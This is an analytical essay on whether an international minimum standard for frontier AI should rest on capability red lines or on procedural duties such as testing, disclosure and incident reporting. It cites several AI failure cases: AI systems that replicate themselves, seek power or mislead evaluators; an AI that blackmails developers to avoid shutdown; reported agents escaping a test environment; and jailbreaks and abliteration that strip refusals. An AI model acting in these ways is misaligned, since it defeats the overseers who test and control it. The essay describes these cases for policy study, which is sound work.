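# Capability red lines or procedural duties: what an international minimum standard for frontier AI should contain

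## What a red line, a process duty and an international floor are

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies develop them, mostly in the United States and China, which makes those two countries the main frontier-hosting states. The risks extend far beyond the countries where the companies are based. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) begins its survey of national rules with this mismatch. One response would be an international floor, a minimum standard for frontier developers that participating states agree not to go below.

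Proposals for an international floor differ over what it should contain. Some consist of red lines, which are rules that something must not happen or exist, whatever precautions anyone took. For example, the Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to agree on a set of them by the end of 2026. Other proposals rely on process duties, which require a developer to carry out a procedure, such as testing a model, publishing a safety framework or reporting incidents, but don't specify the result. A middle course uses trigger thresholds, which are stated levels of capability or risk that, once crossed, create a further duty, such as stronger safeguards or consultation between states.

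A state that regulates its developers alone has to worry about states that don't regulate theirs. The political scientist David Lazer, on a Northeastern University page about his research, describes a "competitive mode" in which states use regulation to differentiate themselves, for example to attract international capital. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), the record of a closed expert session in London in December 2025, includes the concern that companies might bypass regions with strict AI red lines and that a regulatory race to the bottom might follow. A strict rule can also lose its effect abroad without any company relocating. Schwab and colleagues relay an argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply full risk documentation only where a government demands it. They also report the opposite view, that the safety measures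 in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI change the model itself and therefore apply in every market. If the first view is right, states that want higher standards have a reason to seek a common minimum.

### Four things a rule can forbid

People who call for red lines have different kinds of rule in mind. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) describes the Global Call as seeking prohibitions on what an AI system "may be built or used to do", but a ban on building something is a very different law from a ban on using it. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) divides red lines into unacceptable uses by humans and unacceptable behaviours by AI systems. Schwab and colleagues, who had to classify real legal provisions, sort them by whether they target a use, a capability or an outcome. Together, the two schemes give four things a red line could prohibit: a use, a behaviour,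 a capability or an outcome.

A use prohibition bans people, companies or states from using an AI system in a particular way. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans certain kinds of social scoring. A ban on an act covers what the system itself does, such as breaking into a computer, whether or not a human asked for it. A capability red line limits what the system is able to do, even if it never does it. An outcome prohibition bans a harmful result, regardless of anyone's design or intent.

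The distinction between act and capability is the easiest to miss. In autonomous replication, for example, an AI system makes working copies of itself on other computers without human approval. A model may have every skill this requires and never do it. A capability red line forbids that model, but a ban on the act does not. (A use prohibition barely applies, since the system could copy itself without anyone using it.) *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines guarantees that a state could give its rivals about its AI, makes the same distinction between guaranteeing that systems lack a dangerous capability and guaranteeing that they would not use it even if their operator asked. Both guarantees are hard to give. Dangerous capabilities may emerge as a by-product of general progress, so developers would have to suppress them deliberately, and nobody yet knows how to make a system refuse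 reliably.

Published proposals often mix limits on what a system can do with limits on what it does. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, gives two examples under unacceptable behaviours. One is a system designed to be unable to conduct public surveillance, and the other is a system that refuses all requests for help with biological weapons. The first system lacks the capability in question, but the second may well have it, so an inspector would have to test the two in quite different ways.

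### Rules that fix a result and rules that require a plan

The theory behind process duties predates the debate about AI. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a firm's work at which government intervenes. Technology-based rules prescribe the equipment or steps a firm must use. Performance-based rules set a result the firm must reach or avoid and leave the method to the firm. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage and require the firm to identify its own hazards, choose controls, monitor them and correct what goes wrong.

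Most process duties for AI developers are management-based in this sense. On Coglianese and Lazer's account, even a bare duty to disclose information is a basic form of management-based regulation if its purpose is to make managers attend to their own risks. Red lines on capabilities and outcomes are closer to performance-based rules. Bans on particular uses fit the scheme less well and look more like ordinary criminal law.

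The American meat-processing regulations of 1996 are a standard example of management-based regulation. A plant must map its production process, find the points at which it can control contamination, set a limit for each point and state what it will do when a reading exceeds the limit. Government inspectors do not approve the plan in advance, but they can read it, check the plant's records and take their own samples. A plant breaks the rules if its plan is inadequate or if it ships contaminated food, so even this standard example also requires a fixed result. In Massachusetts, firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must analyse that use and draw up a plan to reduce it. A state-authorised planner certifies the plan, but the law does not require the firm to follow it. "Process duty" therefore covers a wide range of rules, and an important difference among them is whether the firm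 must carry out its own plan.

Coglianese and Lazer also offer a test for choosing between the types. Performance-based rules are viable when government can cheaply measure the harm itself or a proxy that tracks it well. Technology-based rules suit industries whose firms are similar and change slowly. The case for management-based rules is strongest where neither condition holds. A capability red line relies on a proxy, because the regulator measures a model rather than the harm it might cause, such as an epidemic.

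One law can contain both red lines and process duties. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain practices outright, and Article 9 requires continuous risk management for high-risk systems, as Coglianese and Crum (2025) point out in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They favour the management-based approach for AI but accept that a few targeted prescriptions can sit alongside a general duty to manage risk.

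### One clause in five versions

Suppose that states want a clause against AI help with making a pathogen. They could write it in any of these ways.

| Object | Wording | Whom it binds | When a breach occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | No person shall use an AI system to make a pathogen for hostile purposes. | Everyone | When someone uses a system in this way |
| Act | No AI system shall give a user actionable help with making such a pathogen, whatever its instructions. | The developer, and any company that offers the system to users | When the system gives the help, even if nobody acts on it |
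| Capability | No developer shall build a model able to give a non-expert significant uplift in making such a pathogen. | The developer | When such a model exists, even if it has no users |
| Outcome | No developer's model shall contribute materially to the creation of such a pathogen. | The developer | When someone has made the pathogen with the model's help |
| None (process duty) | Every developer shall test its models for such uplift before release, publish its methods and report serious incidents to a national authority within 72 hours. | The developer | When the developer skips a test, withholds its methods or misses the deadline |

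The use version adds least to existing law. The Biological Weapons Convention already outlaws such weapons, and several participants in the London session would rather extend existing treaties of this kind to AI than negotiate new ones. To prove a breach, an investigator needs evidence of a person's purchases, laboratory work, chat records and, above all, intent. The World Economic Forum article notes that rules on use typically work through penalties after the fact. A developer whose model supplied the help has not broken this clause.

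Under the act version, an inspector would judge the system by what it wrote, using records of its answers and the results of attempts to trick it. A long run of refusals would not prove that the system complies, because people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get round a system's safety filters. The OECD-hosted article therefore argues that developers need robust behaviour for essentially all human inputs. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is also difficult to define, as members of the World Economic Forum's council on AI concede, because its value depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. An answer that teaches a virologist nothing may give a novice exactly the information they lacked. The wording discussed in London avoids this problem by forbidding responses containing information that can assist malicious actors in developing such weapons, but it is so broad that,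 read literally, it would cover a fair amount of an ordinary microbiology course.

An inspector can learn even less from refusals under the capability version, because a model that declines to answer may still have the knowledge. The inspector needs results from tests run with the model's refusals switched off. These tests should measure uplift, which is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with other available tools. In the usual design, which The Future Society describes in the context of manipulation, researchers compare people working alone, people working with the AI, and the AI working by itself. The clause also needs a figure for how much uplift is too much. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, finds that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" name the right concern but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.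 The capability version is attractive because, as Schwab and colleagues observe, evaluators can test for a capability before release, whereas enforcement against uses and outcomes has to wait for misconduct or harm.

Drafters of a capability clause would also have to define "model". If it means the finished product with its filters, a developer can comply by adding filters, and the capability red line becomes a ban on an act. If it means the underlying model, adding filters does not bring the developer into compliance.

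A breach of the outcome version is the easiest to recognise, but it occurs the latest. An inspector would have to trace the pathogen back to a particular model, presumably through the maker's records and the developer's logs, and show that the model's help was material and that the maker could not have found the same help in a library. For this reason, Schwab and colleagues associate outcome prohibitions with incident reporting and liability. The OECD-hosted article objects that fines and criminal penalties cannot deter behaviours that lead to an irreversible loss of human control. Penalties for causing an epidemic raise much the same difficulty, because they come after the deaths.

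Under the process duty, the inspector mostly reads documents: test protocols, dated results, the published methods and the incident log. A developer could find large uplift, publish its methods, release the model anyway and still comply fully, while a developer that built a harmless model but forgot the test would be in breach. Schwab and colleagues find this structure in Japanese and Taiwanese provisions that prescribe actions against a harm. An actor who takes those actions has met the obligation even if the harm then occurs. They add that a reporting duty is unenforceable unless it specifies who receives the report, what event triggers it, the deadline and the consequences if the firm doesn't report.

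The process duty becomes a trigger threshold if it also requires the developer to put stronger safeguards in place before release when the tests show uplift above a stated level. This needs the same measurement as the capability red line, but a developer whose model crosses the level is in breach only if it releases the model without those safeguards.

Existing rules vary just as widely. For the risk that humans lose control of AI systems, Schwab and colleagues found a categorical ban in Emirati ethics documents, limits on self-replication and real-time kill switches in New South Wales, a requirement of human approval for critical autonomous actions in India, and a process obligation not to proceed in the EU's code of practice. Across all risks, they counted 127 prohibitions, of which 90 target a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Their scheme has no separate category for acts, so the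 count cannot show how often lawmakers forbid what a system does compared with what it can do.

A red line can resemble a process duty when developers bear the burden of proof. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the scientists' meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), puts the onus on developers to show convincingly that they will not cross the lines, whether by testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. A developer under such a rule has to test and document much as it would under a process duty, but it may not proceed if its case is unconvincing.

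### Legal force, and whom a treaty binds

Red lines and procedural duties can each be binding or voluntary. The IDAIS statement sets out red lines but has no legal force. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models that carry systemic risk, and gives the EU's AI Office the power to impose fines. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute runs similar tests, but only on models that companies choose to submit. In the sample that Schwab and colleagues mapped, about half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, compared with only a fifth of the capability prohibitions.

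A treaty binds the states that join it, not the companies inside them, so each state must bind its own developers through domestic law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, takes the usual approach. Each party undertakes not to conduct prohibited research itself, which covers government laboratories, and also "prohibits and prevents" such research by any entity within its jurisdiction. Preventing research requires a state to enforce its ban as well as pass it. The choice between requiring results and requiring procedures therefore applies to states' obligations too. A floor could require governments to ensure that no model with a given capability exists on their territory, or only to enact a testing law and report on its implementation.

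Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, and under a treaty the checker may be a rival government. A foreign inspector would need some assurance about everything a domestic inspector would need to see under each version of the pathogen clause. Sharing test reports with another government is a modest concession compared with letting it probe a frontier model with the refusals switched off.

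Agreements of this kind are usually judged on breadth, meaning how many states join, and depth, meaning how much the agreement changes what they would otherwise do. A floor that required only what leading developers already did could be very broad but change almost nothing. A ban on a capability that those developers expected to reach within months would be deep, but it would bind hardly any frontier developers if the United States and China stayed out.

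## The case for prohibiting outcomes

People who want red lines in an international minimum standard argue that governments can agree on a few things that must never happen, even if they disagree about how to regulate AI, and should settle those first. Computer scientists and the staff of non-profit groups have written most of the texts behind this position, and the texts differ more than the shared phrase "red lines" suggests. Most of them forbid something that could lead to a harmful outcome, rather than the outcome itself. The forbidden thing may be a capability, an act, a kind of release or, in the strictest proposal, the training of any very large model.

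### Five lines from Beijing

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on a list of five red lines that later campaigns cite. They presented the list to senior Chinese officials the next day. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account, lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. It describes the officials as enthusiastic but mentions no commitment from them.

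The IDAIS scientists wrote that a system must not "be able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly give both "approval and assistance". The line covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. The words "be able to" make it a capability red line. But ability depends partly on surroundings. A model with internet access and money to rent servers may be able to copy itself when the same model on a sealed computer cannot, and the scientists did not specify whether sealing the computer is enough. Read strictly, the requirement for assistance means that a system able to build its successor unaided crosses the line even if a manager has approved the project. Participants in the London session that The Future Society recorded pointed out that developers already use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems, which makes any limit on self-improvement contentious.

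Under the red line on power seeking, no AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence", so a system that is able to accumulate power complies as long as it doesn't do so. The rule's scope depends almost entirely on the meaning of "unduly". *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* discusses difficult cases, such as a persuasive answer or an agent that acquires more computing power for a harmless task its user set. It suggests a narrower definition that covers only actions that leave the system substantially more capable of achieving goals in future. That definition might still cover an agent that opens a cloud account to finish a job. The article describes replication as easier to define because it involves identifiable actions and results.

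The scientists' red line for weapons is that no system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". This limits how much help a system may give, but the scientists attached no figure to "substantially". They also mentioned design but not production. The second half of the red line, under which no system should violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions, may fill that gap. Those treaties bind states, so presumably a system must not do what they forbid a state to do.

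The line on cyberattacks is again defined by what a system can do. It covers systems that can autonomously carry out attacks causing serious financial losses or equivalent harm. It therefore doesn't cover a system that only writes tools for a human hacker, however much damage the hacker does. Evaluators also can't let a real attack run to measure the losses, so they would have to estimate them from an attack on a test network.

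Under the line on deception, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines. This line too forbids an ability, and it protects the tests for the others, because clean results on replication or weapons provide little evidence if a model can reliably fool its evaluators.

Three of the lines thus concern an ability, one an act and one a degree of help. According to the organisers' summary, the scientists want to prohibit the development of systems that can replicate, improve, seek power or deceive, or that enable weapons and cyberattacks. This wording loses the differences between the lines by making power seeking an ability and every line a ban on development. A law drafted from the summary would be stricter than one drafted from the statement.

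The scientists in Beijing proposed procedures to enforce their prohibitions. They wanted governments to introduce registration immediately for models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability, so that each government could see the most advanced systems within its borders and stop their distribution if necessary. National regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements, and access to global markets would depend on an international audit of each country's rules. The scientists also asked for working tests before there is a meaningful risk of anyone crossing a line, and called on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Most of these measures are process duties, and the registration rule is a trigger threshold.

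The scientists called their list non-exhaustive and promised to build on it. At later meetings they mostly worked on what should surround it:

- **Venice, 2024.** The participants concentrated on enforcement, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, they proposed that developers demonstrate to their own national authorities that their systems will not cross lines such as those from Beijing. An international body could later set standards for checking this.
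- **Shanghai, 2025.** The signatories called again for red lines and added research on systems that are safe by design, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports.
- **London, 2026.** The subject narrowed to cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) relays a warning that non-state actors with minimal technical capacity will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The signatories' priorities include protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening the safeguards on frontier models and improving evaluation.

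If the London forecast is right that amateurs are about to gain such capabilities through AI, some of the systems that provide them may be ones that the 2024 wording of the Beijing list would have forbidden.

### What the Global Call asks for

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, took the idea to diplomats on 22 September 2025, when she announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. The campaign's launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), names three lead organisers: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed at launch, and the campaign now counts over 300 people and 90 organisations.

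The signatories include former presidents of Colombia and Ireland, a former head of the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons, and several senior people at AI companies, among them OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer. Individual signatures do not commit the signatories' employers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, signed as an organisation, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not.

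The Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make the lines operational, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers' FAQ describes two more modest steps that could be taken by then. The UN General Assembly could take up a resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a group of willing states could issue a ministerial statement that launches treaty negotiations. Neither step would put an enforceable prohibition in place by the deadline.

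The organisers want the eventual treaty to include a clear list of prohibitions, verification that auditors can check, and an independent body, set up by the member states, to oversee implementation. National governments would license advanced systems, require safety audits and punish violations. An international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, could develop standard audits and check systems from any company or country.

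The Call itself contains no list of lines. The organisers offer examples, which they divide into uses and behaviours. Under uses, they would prohibit:

- handing nuclear launch decisions to AI;
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control;
- social scoring and mass surveillance;
- systems that pass as human without disclosing that they are AI;
- AI-generated child sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation of minors;
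- the manipulation of large populations by systems more persuasive than human experts.

The four examples under behaviours are closer to the Beijing list, but some apply to development and others only to deployment or release. The line on self-replication would prohibit both developing and deploying a system that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation. Another would prohibit developing any system that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of it. The line on weapons of mass destruction would prohibit only deployment, and the line on cyberattacks would prohibit only the "uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. A company could therefore build a model with dangerous knowledge of pathogens and keep it in-house without crossing the weapons line. The Beijing scientists made no such exception, since they wanted their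 red lines to cover "developed or deployed systems".

One of the cyber examples also has a moving boundary. It covers systems that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. As defenders get faster, an unchanged model could be over the line one year and within it the next.

### Seven domains in London, six in the campaign's workshops

Between October 2025 and the spring of 2026, the campaign held six workshops in five countries, and its organisers report that the same six areas of risk came up at each. At one of these workshops, the December 2025 London session of the Athens Roundtable conference series, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed what AI should never be permitted to do. The record of that session lists seven areas rather than six.

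| Area | London session | Campaign's workshops | Beijing statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Weapons assistance |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Replication or improvement, power seeking, deception |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Yes | Yes | Cyberattacks |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes, with military escalation | Yes | No |
| Large-scale manipulation | Yes, in one area with children's safety | Yes | No |
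| Children's safety | Yes, in one area with manipulation | Yes, as a separate area | No |
| Autonomous control of critical infrastructure | Yes | No | No |
| Human rights and justice | Yes | No | No |

All six workshop areas appear in the London record, which adds critical infrastructure and human rights. The organisers say that the areas surfaced "independently" at every workshop. This overstates their independence, because the campaign convened all six events for people who had come to discuss red lines. The agreement is also on topics rather than specific rules. In the London record, "loss of control" covers rules as different as a ban on systems that update themselves continuously, a ban on giving advanced models access to large financial services, and a ban on hidden communication between AI systems. The Future Society says that these lines gathered notable support but do not represent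 full consensus.

Both later lists include more rules about how AI is used than the Beijing list does. One of the London proposals, for example, would prohibit AI from deciding criminal sentences, regardless of how capable the system is. A wider list may attract governments and campaigners who care more about surveillance or children than about superintelligence. But it also gives states more to disagree about. Participants in London expected disagreement over human rights in particular, because many of the states in any global agreement are not democracies.

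### The UN human rights chief's appeal

In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for "cast iron guarantees" on the safety of AI in *HRC63*, his opening statement to the Human Rights Council in Geneva (Türk, 2026). At a minimum, he wanted the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains to agree on red lines, with independent verification. Including the supply chains extends the group beyond the states that host frontier AI, presumably to countries that make chips or chipmaking machines. Türk also promised to write to AI companies and urge them to reduce the risks within their control.

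Türk did not propose particular lines, but he came closest when he said that AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, is "too powerful". CNA's *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* connects the remark with July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a supposedly controlled environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Türk's examples are things an AI does, but "too powerful" describes what it is able to do. A ban on escape would require the developer to prevent another one, whereas a limit on power would mean that the developer should not have such a system at all.

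Türk cannot bind any state, and he has limited influence over the United States, the most important one. Farge (2026) reports in *UN rights chief warns AI could pose existential threat* that the United States and Russia both opposed his second term, and that the Trump administration had disengaged from the council the year before.

### Why supporters want a prohibition first

The campaign's organisers call red lines the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree. They argue that even rivals share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders. A prohibition also leaves governments free to differ on everything else. Two states can both ban AI that copies itself without permission, even if one licenses its developers and the other barely regulates them. Common procedures would require them to agree on which documents a developer must produce, who may read them and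 what powers the regulator has.

The organisers' best example, which they cite along with Cold War arms-control treaties, is the 2024 agreement between the United States and China that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. It shows that the two rivals can agree to rule something out. But the agreement restricts a use of AI and didn't require either government to give up an ability that its companies were trying to build, as a ban on systems that can improve themselves would.

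Participants in the London meeting on red lines did not expect a treaty soon either. They broadly agreed that gradual steps through existing coalitions and laws, such as conditions in government purchasing, were more practical than waiting for a treaty, because governments would probably avoid binding constraints. The claim that prohibitions are the easiest measure for states to accept is therefore still mostly a prediction.

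A stronger argument is that a developer can complete every required step and still lawfully release a dangerous model, as under the process version of the pathogen clause. Supporters of red lines want the rule to settle whether the model may exist or be sold, and they compare AI to nuclear power. A nuclear plant's operator must prove that the probability of failure is extremely low before starting the plant, even if nobody yet knows how to design one that reliable. According to the OECD-hosted article, the required level of safety for AI should likewise depend on what people need to be protected from, not on what developers can currently achieve. A developer that could not prove its system safe would have to redesign it.

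Applied strictly, a red line with the burden of proof on developers could keep most current frontier models off the market. On whether developers of today's large language models can prove that their systems will stay within a red line, the article concedes that "probably they cannot". The models' inner workings are too opaque for a high-confidence guarantee, and the models learn by imitating people, which does not make them safe even when the imitation is accurate. A low average error rate would not be enough either, because of jailbreaks. Supporters accept this consequence and want developers to move to designs whose safety they can verify, but a government that hosts the industry may well see this as a ban on its leading companies.

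The organisers reply that companies have already begun to accept limits of this kind. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, leading developers promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". In its framework, OpenAI pledges to halt development of a model with critical cyber capabilities until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Both limits lift once the safeguards are good enough, whereas a red line applies whatever precautions a developer has taken, so the pledges are better evidence for trigger thresholds than for prohibitions.

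Supporters also argue that some harms cannot be undone, so the law must act before they occur. At the time of the Seoul summit, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published a case for applying the precautionary principle. It argued that countries urgently needed a consensus on international red lines because uncertainty was high, the stakes were very large and progress might be exponential. Participants in London said that once a system can deceive its overseers well, or secure its own survival, there may be little time left to intervene with safety measures.

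If that is right, fines after the event are not enough. A licensing rule that keeps a model off the market until it passes its tests would act in advance, as a prohibition does, but the two differ when a government wants to make an exception. A regulator with discretion can approve a dangerous model because the paperwork is good or because a rival country is ahead, whereas a government that has accepted a true red line has given up that choice. Participants in London doubted that governments would give it up. They expected governments and companies to cite national security and to claim that superficial human oversight was enough.

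### The missing list

The obvious objection to the Global Call is that it seeks agreement on red lines without specifying them. People can easily support a ban on what is "unacceptable" while the word is undefined, and some of the 300 signatories would probably disagree over a draft that defined it.

The organisers reply that the omission is deliberate. They write that their campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and that definitions must come from dialogue between scientists and diplomats. They want specialists to draft the red lines for their own fields. As an early step, they cite a March 2026 report by the international body responsible for the chemical weapons ban, which begins to list possible misuses of AI.

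The OECD-hosted article proposes a method for drafting red lines. Experts first describe clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then work through the cases in between until the remaining ambiguity is negligible. Policymakers, regulators and experts are responsible for this work, and the burden shifts to developers only when the line is precise enough to test.

It is reasonable for a petition to leave the drafting of specific lines for later, since it is a poor place to settle how much help with a pathogen is too much. But this weakens the claim that red lines are the easy part. States can readily agree that some lines should exist, but a government learns which of its own companies' models would cross them only when the lines are drafted.

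### A treaty that stops short of the capability

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* avoids much of this vagueness by being far stricter. Its drafters, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

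A treaty could simply forbid anyone to create a superintelligence. The trouble is that the first clear evidence of a breach might be the superintelligence itself. The drafters therefore restrict the activities that lead to it. Their main limit applies to the total amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
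- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval and must accept monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, training is free.

By the drafters' figures, training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025. Both amounts exceed the treaty's upper limit, so developers could not train either model again, though people could keep using existing models.

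To check compliance, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that locates the world's AI chips, tracks new ones and monitors how their owners use them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The drafters consider this feasible because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can measure how close a model is to superintelligence.

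The drafters give several reasons for not waiting until a dangerous capability appears. Nobody can reliably predict when it will, so a limit near the expected danger point might come too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models, and controls on use would be much more invasive. A model that can do AI research could also offset hardware restrictions by finding more efficient training methods. Delay also gives chips time to spread and governments time to build secret facilities.

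A limit on training compute becomes less effective as training methods improve. The drafters cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today, and developers could do it without approval. Sudden advances would shorten the time further. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods, which the drafters call "normally a bad idea" but necessary here. The other drawbacks they list include lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead, the exposure of sensitive information to inspectors and new opportunities for authoritarian governments.

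Whether a halt is worth those drawbacks depends mainly on two judgements. The drafters believe that developers are not on track to make a superintelligence safe before they build one, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller, or who expects early AI systems to help solve the safety problem in time, has little reason to accept a halt that could last for decades. The drafters doubt that early systems would be capable enough to do this work or could be trusted with it.

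They also concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They propose to reach it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures between states.

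## The case for procedural duties

A minimum standard could also consist of procedural duties. Every frontier developer would test its models in a comparable way, disclose the results, let outsiders check them and report serious incidents. Supporters argue that governments can agree on these duties sooner than on capability limits, and that nobody can draft good limits without the information they produce. Two initiatives from November 2026 take this approach: the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, and a proposal the UN Secretary-General made at a summit in Barbados two weeks later.

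### The Paris Call, commitment by commitment

On 9 November Emmanuel Macron, the French president, brought together about fifty political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. Governments and companies signed the same text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The French presidency describes it as the first to gather company commitments to a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). That claim covers only commitments to a coordinated response, because developers had already made safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. The Dutch version, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. The United States and China are not among the governments listed.

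Global News notes in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that the Call has no legal force, so even its firmest sentences are only political promises. The wording still matters because a later law or treaty could well start from it.

| Commitment | Firm promises | Softer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation and risk management | Establish a common framework; publish findings in a standard format; create a public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings; the repository "could" include test protocols and results |
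| Accountability by role: all signatories | Ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards, under national oversight and with independent evaluation | The standards are whatever national authorities set or recognise |
| Accountability by role: developers | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks; install mechanisms to shut models down | Support outside evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"; recognise the importance of internal monitoring |
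| Accountability by role: governments | None specific to them | Recognise the need for laws that clarify who answers for large-scale damage, including across borders |
| Incident reporting and early warning | Share information; offer whistleblowers confidential channels | Recognise the value of stronger reporting arrangements; explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |

The common framework in the first commitment would concentrate on misuse, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and on loss of control. These dangers also top most lists of red lines, but in Paris they became subjects for testing. The signatories did not agree on what test result would require anyone to act. If a company's model gave novices substantial help with a pathogen, the company would at most have to publish the finding, and perhaps not even that, since a careful evaluator would treat the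 details as sensitive. The signatories also did not settle who decides which details are sensitive.

The second commitment contains the strongest language, but it leaves the content of the standards to "competent national authorities". In the EU, those standards are laws backed by fines, but in a country whose authorities have set no standards, a developer has nothing to comply with. Two governments could therefore both honour the Call while holding their developers to very different levels of safety. The Call sets no shared limit on risk, although any signatory can set its own.

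The commitment to independent evaluation is also weaker for developers. All signatories commit to it as part of strict compliance, but the paragraph on developers limits it to cases where it is appropriate and proportionate, and says it should be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives outside evaluators a few days with a model before release could cite its existing practice as a reason not to give them longer. ABC Color's summary omits these qualifications, so its readers would think that developers had agreed unconditionally to let qualified experts evaluate their systems. The duty to disclose known risks is not qualified in this way, but developers can disclose only the risks they know about, and outside evaluation is meant partly to find the ones they don't.

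The signatories recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, AI control incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". The last phrase is useful because it covers near misses. However, Schwab and colleagues' test for an enforceable reporting duty requires a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence. The Call names no recipient, sets no deadline beyond "timely" and attaches no consequence. Its trigger is also incomplete, because the signatories have yet to agree on how to classify incidents. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) points out that the French presidency's communiqué had no timetable or sanctions either. The promise to whistleblowers is much firmer, because it is clear who must act and anyone can check whether a government has opened a channel.

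### A commitment to be able to stop

The clause closest to an outcome rule concerns shutdown. Developers promise fail-safe ways to halt any model operations "within their control", without the qualifier "where appropriate". The promise applies even before release, while a model is still in training or only in internal use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face at that stage. An inspector could check compliance by asking the developer to stop a running model and seeing whether it stops, without reading any plan.

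The promise developers made in Paris is still weaker than the Global Call's example of a red line on shutdown, which a developer would breach by building a system that people cannot stop, however good its emergency procedures looked. The developers promised only to install a mechanism. They didn't guarantee that it would work or specify when they would use it, and the text lists restrictions and pauses as examples alongside full shutdowns.

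The words "within their control" narrow the promise further by excluding copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also seem to exclude copies that a thief, or the model itself, has placed on somebody else's computers, so the clause may not help with autonomous replication once it has happened. The developers acknowledged only that people can remove safeguards from open-weight models, for example by abliteration, which edits a model so that it no longer refuses requests.

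### What Guterres proposed in Bridgetown

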